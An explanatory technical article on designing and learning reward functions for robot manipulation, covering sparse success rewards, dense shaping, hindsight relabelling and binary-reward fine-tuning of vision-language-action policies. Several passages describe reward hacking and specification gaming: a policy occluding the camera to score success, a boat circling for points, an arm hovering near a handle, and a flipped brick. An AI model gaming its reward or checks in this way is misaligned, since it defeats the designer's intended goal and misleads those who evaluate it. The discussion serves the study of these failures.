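# Learning reward models to match sparse task success in robot manipulation

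## Rewards, fitness functions and the reward design problem

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each action, the machine receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. Robotics researchers use this method for skills that nobody knows how to program directly, such as turning a key or folding a cloth. The algorithms work with almost any reward, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice is harder than it looks for a robot that handles objects.

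The easiest way to judge a manipulation robot is to check at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded. A reward given only for success usually provides too little feedback to learn from, and more detailed hand-written rewards often train the wrong behaviour. One remedy is to make the reward adjustable, and to learn it or search for it until a robot trained on it does well at the task. Such an adjustable reward is a reward model, whether it is a weighted formula, a program or a neural network.

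### The drawer task

Picture a robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers, one above another, all shut. Its job is to open the middle one. (The numbers in this example are for illustration only.)

Twenty times a second the arm and cabinet are in some *state*: the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper, how far out each drawer is. The robot responds with an *action*, a small movement of the arm or fingers. The rule that picks the action from what the robot observes is its *policy*, usually a neural network. An attempt lasts ten seconds, or 200 steps, and the record of one attempt is a *rollout*. The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

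$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on the last step of the attempt counts less than a seventh as much as the same reward on the first step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

Let $x$ be how far the middle drawer is open and $d$ the distance from the gripper to its handle, both in metres. A *sparse reward* for the task is

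$$R_{\text{sparse}} = 1 \text{ at the first step where } x \ge 0.15, \text{ and } 0 \text{ at every other step.}$$

A *dense reward*, which gives graded feedback at every step, might be

$$R_{\text{dense}} = -d + 5x.$$

The arm now receives more reward for moving towards the handle, and further reward for each centimetre it pulls. Whoever wrote the formula guessed the value 5.

The designer evaluates the trained policy with a *fitness function*, $F$, which is the fraction of 100 rollouts that end with the middle drawer at least 15 centimetres open. If 62 do, the policy scores 0.62. $F$ uses the same test as the sparse reward, but it applies to a whole policy after training rather than to single steps during training, as a reward does.

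### Separating reward from fitness

Reinforcement learning traditionally uses one function for both evaluation and guidance. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) object in *Strong Mitigation* that this confounds the two purposes. The separation goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), a paper for cognitive scientists that uses evolution as its model. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals find food, warmth or play rewarding. On this view, the agent learns to maximise the reward, while somebody else, or evolution, judges the result by its fitness. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness.

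*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for robot control, gives the compact form now in use. It is called the reward design problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

In the formula, $M$ is the environment, made up of the arm, the cabinet and the physics that governs them. $R$ is one candidate reward. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the procedure that trains a policy in $M$, including the learning algorithm, the network size and the amount of practice, so $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the procedure produces from $R$. $F$ gives that policy a score. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over training runs, because training involves chance and the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, for instance every reward of the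 form $-d + wx$ with $w$ between 0 and 10. The $\arg\max$ picks out the reward with the highest average score, and the $\in$ allows for ties.

Solving the problem takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, and the outer loop changes the reward according to the policy's fitness. The formula does not include the return. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the return by ten, but this would not mean the policy was any better.

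In many settings the outer loop has no access to the internals of $F$ either. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to write rewards, assumes that the designer can learn about $F$ only by submitting a policy and reading its score.

Fitness originally had a wider meaning. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which extended the framework, used $F$ to score the agent's entire history and averaged the scores over a range of environments. Under that definition, a robot that tore off forty handles while learning could lose fitness for each one. The compact formula scores only the final policy, so handles broken during training don't reduce fitness.

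### An agent that had to learn to drink

The 2009 paper tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, with barriers to walk around. Food was in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

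The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the expected return from each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on it. Each function assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each function, they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps in sampled environments and averaged the agent's fitness.

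Many candidates beat the best fitness-based reward, meaning the best one that distinguished only "hungry" from "not hungry". The best candidate overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1.0 or 0.5 for having just eaten. It therefore penalized a hungry agent an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones penalized thirst, but the useful range of penalties was narrow. If the penalty was too large, the agent kept its thirst down but ate too little.

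A reward that was positive for eating and zero otherwise, the closest to the drawer's sparse reward, did very badly. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the agent's value estimates start near zero, so a small negative reward for ordinary steps makes untried actions look better than familiar ones and leads the agent to explore. With zero reward for those steps, the agent lacks this incentive.

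This experiment uses a toy world and a lookup-table agent, so the result carries over to robot arms only as a proof of possibility. It does establish that rewarding something the designer does not value in itself can produce a fitter agent. The term $-d$ in the drawer reward does the same thing by rewarding the gripper for being near the handle, which is not valuable in itself.

### Why the best reward depends on the learner

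With unlimited time, an agent could have discovered from the food reward alone that water was useful. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed rewards can help agents with limited computing resources. Which reward helps depends on the agent's limitations.

The best reward for an agent can depend on how long the agent has to learn. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) built a grid in which the designer valued an eaten worm at 0.04 and an eaten fish at 1.0. Worms were easy to get, but to eat a fish, the agent had to carry a worm to the pond without eating it on the way. Sorg searched for the best reward at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent lived long enough to learn to fish but not long enough to benefit from it, and the best reward rated worms highly and *penalised*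 fish, the reverse of the designer's own ranking. From 26,000 steps, the signs flipped. When the agent was trained on the designer's own values, even with the most favourable constant added to them, learning to fish was not worthwhile until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

A shortage of memory can do more damage. In the 2010 extension a simulated bird looked for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. It could not see the worm until it stood on it, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared at one of the other two ends. The bird planned as though its current observation were the whole story, with no record of which ends it had just checked. Singh and colleagues compared three versions over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 environments:

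| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 60.51 |
| Best found: a small weight on eating, a large one on actions not taken recently | 408.70 |

When trained on the designer's own objective, the bird did far worse than one moving at random, because its faulty model led it back to places where worms used to be. Rewarding actions not taken recently improved its performance partly because such a reward depends on the bird's past actions, so it supplies some of the memory that the bird's planner lacked.

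Sorg varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan in a version of this world where it could always see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away. With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward could help. When it could plan ahead, but not far enough to reach the worm from every position, a reward that encouraged systematic exploration recovered part of the lost performance. With eight or more steps of planning, the plain reward for eating produced the best possible behaviour, so a designed reward no longer had an advantage.

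In general, if an agent can find the best policy for any reward it receives, no other reward can do better than the fitness function itself. Reward design therefore compensates for limitations in the learner. With unlimited practice and perfect exploration, a robot could learn the drawer task from a success-only reward.

The return has to rank policies in the same order as $F$, and discounting can change that order. Suppose one policy opens the drawer at step 20 in 80 per cent of attempts and another opens it at step 150 every time. Under the sparse reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, the faster policy earns an average return of about 0.65 and the slower one about 0.22, but $F$ is 0.8 for the faster policy and 1.0 for the slower one. Sorg notes that designers often train with discounting and evaluate without it, so this mismatch is common.

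For limited learners, the formula guarantees only that the best candidate will do no worse than the designer's own reward, as long as that reward is among the candidates. Finding the best candidate may still be hard. The 2009 experiment tested all 3,240 candidates, and for a robot arm each test may require a full training run. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing that a better reward exists and showing that the search for it is worth the computation. They report the second, stronger result in several small simulated worlds and in the board game Othello. Whether it holds for manipulation depends on the resources a training run requires, and cannot be determined from their experiments.

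### Two meanings of "matching the evaluation"

When researchers speak of a reward that matches the task-level evaluation, they may have either of two procedures in mind.

One way to solve the reward design problem is to train a policy on each candidate reward, measure each policy's fitness, and keep the reward whose policy scores highest, whatever form that reward takes. Another way to get a reward is to label recorded rollouts as successes or failures and train a reward model to give the successes high scores. The model is tested for accuracy on rollouts it has not seen, and it can pass that test before anyone has trained a policy on it.

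A reward can be good for training an agent but poor for evaluating recorded behaviour, or the reverse. Sorg's penalty for eating fish would be useless for evaluating recorded lifetimes, since it lowers the score for exactly what the designer valued, yet it trained the best agent for its span of lifetimes. Conversely, a network could label 98 per cent of recorded drawer rollouts correctly and still give a high score to an odd posture absent from the recordings, and a policy in training tries many odd postures.

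*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some evidence on whether good rewards resemble the one an expert wrote. Across ten simulated manipulation tasks, how closely an automatically found reward resembled the benchmark's handwritten reward had almost no relation to the trained policy's score (a rank correlation of −0.08). On a set of simpler control tasks the correlation was +0.08, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. This is only indirect evidence about label fitting, because the comparison was with handwritten rewards rather than success labels.

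CARD, one of the methods in that benchmark, combines the two procedures. It keeps rollouts from earlier rounds and tests each new reward for agreement with their success labels by checking whether it ranks the successful rollouts above the failures. It trains only with rewards that pass this check, which takes much less compute than training.

### Learned reward, fitness and intended goal

So far $F$ has stood in for what the designer wants. For the drawer it is a thin substitute. The designer presumably also wants the other two drawers to stay shut, the contents to stay inside and the cabinet to stay upright, and none of this enters a count of rollouts with $x \ge 0.15$. The *intended goal* is everything the designer wants, including requirements that nobody wrote down. Four imaginary rollouts, scored by a reward model that works from camera images, show how the three quantities can disagree:

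| What happens | Learned reward | Success under $F$ | Intended goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm eases the middle drawer open | High | Yes | Yes |
| The gripper blocks the camera's view of a shut drawer | High | No | No |
| The arm yanks the drawer open and the cabinet tips over | High | Yes | No |
| The arm opens the drawer properly in unfamiliar lighting | Low | Yes | Yes |

The blocked camera is a false positive, a failed rollout that the reward model scores as a success. A policy that learns to produce such rollouts is reward hacking, meaning that it gains high reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. The tipped cabinet is a different problem, because it would remain even if the reward model agreed perfectly with $F$.

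Writers on AI safety often start from the intended goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models a designer whose true preferences are too complex to specify and an agent that optimises a proxy for them. It writes the true preferences as $r^*$, which is easy to confuse with the $R^*$ of the reward design problem. $R^*$ is the most useful reward to train on, and it may contradict the designer's preferences, as in the fish example.

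The reward design problem takes $F$ as given, as Sorg acknowledges. He describes a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward didn't penalise that. He sets this difficulty aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. A perfect search will find the reward whose policy scores best on $F$, so if tipping the cabinet is the surest way to open the drawer, the policy will tip the cabinet.

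## Why a success-only reward is hard to learn from and hard to measure

A robot arm rewarded only for success may never open the middle drawer in a realistic amount of practice, and then the learning algorithm has no reward to learn from.

Many robot learning algorithms are policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

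Here $J$ is the average return and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. The *advantage*, $A(s,a)$, is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout returns zero, no action has done better than any other, so all the estimated advantages are zero and the policy does not change. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the gradient of any policy with some randomness in its actions shrinks towards zero as rewards become rarer.

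### Eleven days to the first success

Suppose, as an invented example, that the untrained arm reaches the handle by chance in 1 rollout of 50, closes its fingers on the handle in 1 of 50 of those, and pulls the drawer far enough in 1 of 50 of those. The chance of success is then 1 in 50 × 50 × 50, so the first success takes 125,000 rollouts on average. At 7.5 seconds each, these rollouts would take about 11 days of continuous motion without resets. Adding ten seconds between rollouts to return the arm to its starting position would raise this to about 25 days. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 125,000 rollouts succeeds.

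The total depends heavily on each stage's chance of success. If each stage worked 1 time in 5, the first success would take 125 rollouts on average, or about 16 minutes. Most methods for learning from a sparse reward try to improve these odds or to learn something from failed rollouts.

### Deciding whether the drawer is open

In a simulator, the drawer's position $x$ is stored in memory, so checking for success takes one line of code. Checking a physical drawer requires a sensor on its rail, a camera with a classifier trained to recognise success, or a person watching. Each of these adds expense and can give wrong results.

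Small measurement errors matter near the success threshold. If a camera estimates the drawer's position with an error of 1 centimetre (one standard deviation), a drawer that is 14.5 centimetres open will pass a 15-centimetre test about three times in ten. Errors also matter more when success is rare. If the check wrongly passed only 1 in 1,000 failed rollouts, the 125,000 rollouts in the example would produce about 125 false positives for one real success, and the policy would learn mostly from failures labelled as successes.

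Someone also has to define success. If the task is to open a drawer, they must decide whether the drawer has to stay open, for how long, and whether to limit the force used. Published experiments use different criteria. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) counted a simulated box as delivered if it ended within 7 centimetres of its target, although the box was only 5 centimetres wide, and allowed 20 centimetres for a puck that slid across a table. *SITCOM* (2025), which tested pretrained robot policies in simulation, reports both "complete" and "partial" success rates. One policy that had to put a carrot on a plate had a complete success rate of 9.7 per cent and a partial success rate of 47.2 per cent.

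After each attempt, the scene has to go back to its starting state. A simulator does this with a command. On a real cabinet, a person or the robot has to shut the drawer, and if the robot does it, it needs a second skill with its own test of success. Andrychowicz and colleagues' training schedule came to at least 160,000 episodes, which would require many resets by hand or by robot on a real cabinet.

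### Learning from failed rollouts

The method in that paper, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed rollout as a successful attempt at a different goal. If the arm was told to open the drawer 15 centimetres and opened it only 4, the rollout is still a good example of how to open the drawer 4 centimetres.

The policy therefore receives the goal as an input alongside its observations. After each rollout, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal and its reward. It then stores the same steps again with a goal that the rollout did reach, and recalculates the reward for that goal. The policy learns from both copies. As it gets better at easy goals, its rollouts reach harder ones, which become new training examples.

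Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. Standard deep Q-learning failed beyond 13 bits (8,192 possible patterns). With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits.

They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air, again with only a binary reward. The learning algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. The best version drew four or eight extra goals for each step from what happened later in the same rollout. Above eight, performance fell because too little of the memory still held the original goals. Relabelling also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal, though training on many goals was faster.

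The same experiments included dense rewards based on the distance from the object to its target. Agents trained on these rewards solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. The formulas were simple, but designers often write more elaborate ones, such as the five-term reward another group used for stacking Lego bricks.

To use hindsight replay, the designer must be able to express the task as a goal, work out which goal any given state satisfies, and compute the reward for a goal the robot wasn't pursuing. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from data its current policy would not have produced.

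The failures must also reach something useful. If the arm never touches the drawer, every relabelled goal is "0 centimetres open", which the arm achieves by doing nothing. Andrychowicz and colleagues had this problem with lifting, which they could not train until they started half of the rollouts with the box already in the gripper. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites this as a limit of the method, but according to a footnote in Andrychowicz and colleagues' paper, training also worked without the head start if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

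Tasks with several stages are harder to learn because a robot that fails at one stage produces no examples of the next. If it fails to pick up a ball, for instance, it never throws it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback*, Manela (2020) found that the original method could not handle such sequences, so he added a curriculum of sub-tasks. He also notes that relabelling biases what the agent learns. *ARCHER* (2018) relates this problem to people's tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome was once it has happened. For example, if a sticky drawer happens to open on one pull, the relabelled rollout makes that pull look more reliable than it is.

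### Starting from demonstrations

A person can also demonstrate the task, usually by steering the arm remotely. The robot can copy the recordings directly or use them as a starting point for reinforcement learning. In the drawer example, even a clumsy copy that usually reaches the handle would cut the wait by a factor of nearly 50.

Demonstrations take equipment and skilled labour. Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, point out that unskilled demonstrators can produce poor policies, and that methods that handle bad demonstrations usually need either a way to grade them or many good ones. A robot that learns purely by imitation also has difficulty outperforming its teacher.

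Kilinc and colleagues generated demonstrations without people by training a simulated object to move to its target as if it could move on its own. This is much easier than learning to control an arm and needs only a sparse reward. They then rewarded the robot for making the object move in the same way. Across 13 simulated tasks, including stacking and handling non-rigid objects, the method generally learned faster and succeeded more often than the alternatives. It makes the sparse reward denser without anyone having to write the formula. However, it assumes that a robot can produce the motion the object learned, and a drawer could learn to open itself even if it had no handle the robot could grasp.

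### Rewarding exploration

Exploration bonuses require neither goals nor demonstrations. The algorithm adds a second reward for trying new things:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. One common bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the robot has visited the current state, so the bonus is larger in unfamiliar states. Another rewards the robot for actions whose results a learned model fails to predict.

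Counting visits is awkward when positions vary continuously, so Andrychowicz and colleagues divided the space into a grid and tuned both its spacing and the size of the bonus. Their best version made some progress on sliding the puck and none on the other two tasks. Cho and Tran add that a bonus that is badly scaled or keeps changing can drown out the reward for completing the task.

Novelty is also a poor guide to useful manipulation. Dai and colleagues point out that knocking a box off a table leads to more unfamiliar states than lifting it, so a novelty bonus favours the wrong action. They instead propose rewarding *empowerment*, which measures how strongly the robot's actions determine what happens to the object. Lifting a box scores well because its effect is predictable. However, an arm that rarely touches the box provides almost no data for estimating empowerment, so they still had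 to begin training with a novelty bonus. Their method beat other exploration bonuses in simulated lifting and pick-and-place, but only pick-and-place tested a strict 0-or-1 reward, because the lifting reward was graded by height above a threshold.

Cho and Tran keep the bonus out of the final objective. Their algorithm copies the policy several times, trains each copy briefly on a different bonus, and measures how well the copies do on the real task. It then works backwards through those training steps to find a change to the original policy that would have made the copies more successful. At least one copy still has to find the task reward for this to work.

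### Fine-tuning a policy that sometimes succeeds

The arithmetic so far assumes an arm that starts by moving more or less at random. Many robots now start instead with a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Developers pretrain it on images, text and robot recordings, then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. The resulting policy may be unreliable, but it often succeeds on at least some attempts.

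Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained such a policy further with the simplest possible reward. A rollout receives 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise, and every action in the rollout gets the same score. The policy makes eight attempts from each starting scene, and the algorithm computes the advantage by comparing them:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

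If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the algorithm discards the group and samples another. Besides this resampling, Li and colleagues made the policy's choices more random during training and loosened the limit on how quickly unlikely actions could become common. Each of the three changes raised success by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points on a set of long tasks.

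The starting policies had learned from demonstrations of the test tasks. Average success rates before and after reinforcement learning were as follows:

| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (single-arm simulation), 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| Long LIBERO tasks only, one demonstration per task | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 1.0 (two-arm simulation), four tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
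| RoboTwin 2.0 (two-arm simulation), twelve tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on physical arms, after training in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The most striking result here is on the long LIBERO tasks. With one demonstration per task, the policy succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning with a binary reward raised that to more than 90 per cent. This was higher than the 86.5 per cent achieved by the policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task without reinforcement learning.

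The binary reward also left the robot free to choose its method. In a task of moving a can next to a pot, every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can and setting it down, but after training, the policy pushed the can into place. A dense reward for grasping would have discouraged pushing.

These results make it hard to argue that sparse rewards are infeasible for manipulation in general, but learning from them still takes many rollouts. Li and colleagues used batches of 64 scenes with eight attempts each, and their training curves for the long tasks run to about 300 updates. That is roughly 150,000 rollouts across ten tasks, not counting the discarded groups.

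Later work also trains in simulation. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) presents a faster software framework for this, and its summary on Hugging Face lists final success rates of 98.11 per cent on 130 LIBERO tasks and 97.66 per cent on 25 tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill. These figures don't show how much training improved success. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) used a smaller model and 5,120 training episodes per task. At 7.5 seconds each, those episodes would take just under 11 hours of motion on a physical arm, which is long but conceivable. It trained with only one random seed, so another run might give different results.

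### When sparse rewards still fail

Li and colleagues tested how much the starting policy matters on five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. They began with the same pretrained model and varied the number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the model never succeeded, so every reward was zero and training achieved nothing. Demonstrations, not general pretraining, had solved the exploration problem for these tasks.

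Low starting success rates cause trouble for a similar reason. If a policy succeeds 17.3 per cent of the time on every scene, about 78 per cent of groups of eight will contain both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1.2 per cent, only about 9 per cent of groups will. At the drawer example's rate of 1 in 125,000, the algorithm would discard more than 15,000 groups for each one it could use. On a task of picking up two bottles, the policy that started at 1.2 per cent reached only 4.3 per cent.

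Li and colleagues conclude that training barely helps below some threshold of initial ability. In their results, though, that threshold doesn't appear to be a fixed success rate. With 100 demonstrations, success at moving the can rose from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent, while success at placing a phone on a stand started slightly higher, at 10.1 per cent, but reached only 18.8 per cent.

A pretrained model may not clear the threshold on a new task. In *SITCOM*'s tests of four pretrained policies on three simulated tasks, complete success rates ranged from 0 to 48.6 per cent. When stacking one block on another, the best policy completely succeeded in 4.2 per cent of attempts.

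There is less evidence from physical robots. Li and colleagues trained entirely in simulation, where success is easy to check and resets take no effort. Their policy improved on real arms, but it still succeeded at placing a cup only 10 per cent of the time and at picking up a bottle 14 per cent of the time. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL performed poorly at folding a shirt and that its training sometimes became unstable. This is weak evidence against binary rewards themselves, because it comes from the developers of a competing method, who note that SimpleVLA-RL does not officially support the type of model involved.

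*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a way to train a robot from its own experience using one label per episode, success or failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A second network learns from these rewards to predict how many steps remain until success, which gives the policy graded feedback during an attempt without a handwritten formula. The method still depends on each episode's label being correct.

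## Why handwritten dense rewards train the wrong behaviour

Rewarding the arm for getting close gives it a learning signal when success is too rare to learn from. But the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole rollout, and a small reward that the arm can collect repeatedly may add up to more than the reward for finishing.

### Hovering beside the handle

Suppose, as another invented example, that the arm earns 0.1 at every step while its gripper is near the handle, and 1 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. The gripper reaches the handle with 150 steps left. Counting from that moment, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that hovers until time runs out earns

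$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{150}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 7.8$$

An arm that opens the drawer at step 50 earns the hovering reward for 50 steps and then the discounted reward for success:

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{50} \approx 3.95 + 0.61 \approx 4.6$$

The policy that never opens the drawer has the higher return and a fitness of zero.

A bigger reward for success can still encourage the policy to delay. If opening the drawer earns 7, doing so at step 50 gives a total return of about 8.2, more than hovering to the end. But each extra step beside the handle adds another 0.1, while discounting reduces the final reward by only 1 per cent. For any final reward below 10, the best policy therefore waits until the last possible step to open the drawer, and a slight mistake in timing makes it fail.

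The formula $-d + 5x$ from the first drawer example would have a similar flaw if success ended the episode. An arm that held the drawer 14 centimetres open would earn about 0.7 at every step until time ran out, while pulling it one centimetre further would end the episode and stop the rewards.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, describes an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

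### A shaping term that cancels out

Adding a reward for being near the handle is an example of reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids the hovering problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

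$$B(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum simplifies because neighbouring terms cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it; the second adds $\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever state the arm is in, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The arm's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

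Let the potential be 1 near the handle and 0 everywhere else. The returns in the drawer example are then:

| Behaviour from the handle onwards | Reward for success only | With 0.1 per step near the handle | With the potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover for 150 steps | 0 | 7.8 | −1.0 |
| Open the drawer at step 50 | 0.6 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

Both returns in the last column are negative because both rollouts start at the handle, where the potential is 1. The return for opening the drawer is 0.6 higher than for hovering, the same difference as under the success reward alone.

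*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) recounts a proof by Ng and colleagues that this kind of shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. Other shaping terms may change that set.

### Choosing a potential

The proof leaves open which potential to use. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies it and does nothing. The ideal choice would be the *optimal value function*, $V^*(s)$, which is the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy. With $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped reward for an action is on average

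$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big]$$

If $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the arm could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who could write down $V^*$ would not need to train the robot, because $V^*$ already contains the solution. For several standard algorithms, adding a potential term has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero, so the shaping helps only as much as the designer's initial guess does.

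Distance to the handle is a rough measure of progress. Fingers pressed against the drawer front may be a centimetre from the handle and useless, but once they are hooked behind it, the task is nearly solved. A potential that captured this difference would need the position of the handle relative to each finger, which a physical robot usually has to estimate from camera images.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, measured how much such estimates can reduce task success, using an ordinary dense reward rather than a potential. A simulated arm had to lift a block, and its reward rose as the gripper approached. When a neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres, the trained policy lifted the block in 65 per cent of attempts. When the reward used the true position, the policy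 succeeded in about 99 per cent. Starting with the noisy reward and switching partway through training to a reward for completed stages of the task also gave about 99 per cent, but this requires an accurate check of whether each stage is complete.

With a potential term, such errors would not change which policy is best, provided each estimate entered the formula consistently, once as $\Phi(s')$ and once as $\Phi(s)$, so that the errors cancelled. They would still give the arm bad guidance during training.

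The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy, which a limited learner may never find. Sorg's penalty for eating fish helped a short-lived agent by changing which policy was optimal, which a potential-based shaping term cannot do.

### Stacking Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, show how much detail a manipulation reward can need. Their simulated arm had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared a success-only reward with three rewards that also gave credit for parts of the task:

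| Reward | What the arm earned | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 for stacked bricks | Nothing |
| Grasp | Also 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Also 0.125 for having its fingertips around the brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Full composite | Also graded rewards for approaching the first brick (up to 0.125) and for carrying it towards the second (0.25 to 0.5) | To stack |

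The arm learned to solve the task from the ordinary starting position only with the last reward, which guided it through nearly every part of the movement. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 tests from random starting positions.

This reward avoids the hovering problem because the policy keeps receiving it after success. Popov and colleagues report returns above 100 for policies that stack reliably, which is possible only if the policy receives 1 at every remaining step once the bricks are stacked. Holding a brick in the air for the whole episode could return at most 75.

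Several earlier versions of the reward failed. One led the arm to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Under another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues warn that in complex tasks a small mistake in the reward can make learning fail completely. They add that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate the bricks.

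The success-only reward was enough, without the extra rewards, when each episode started at a random point along a path taken by an already trained policy. Every training run then learned to stack within 1 million steps, whereas the composite reward needed up to 10 million from the ordinary start. This method requires a policy or a person that can already do the task. The success-only reward still failed when some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper.

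### The flipped brick

A third failure from the same project became a well-known example in AI safety. Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent raised that face by turning the brick upside down, which took much less effort than lifting it onto the blue brick as intended.

Popov and colleagues mention the incident only briefly, saying that the agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. The two accounts seem to disagree about whether the reward was for height or for grasping. A reader of the post also asked why the agent hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face even higher.

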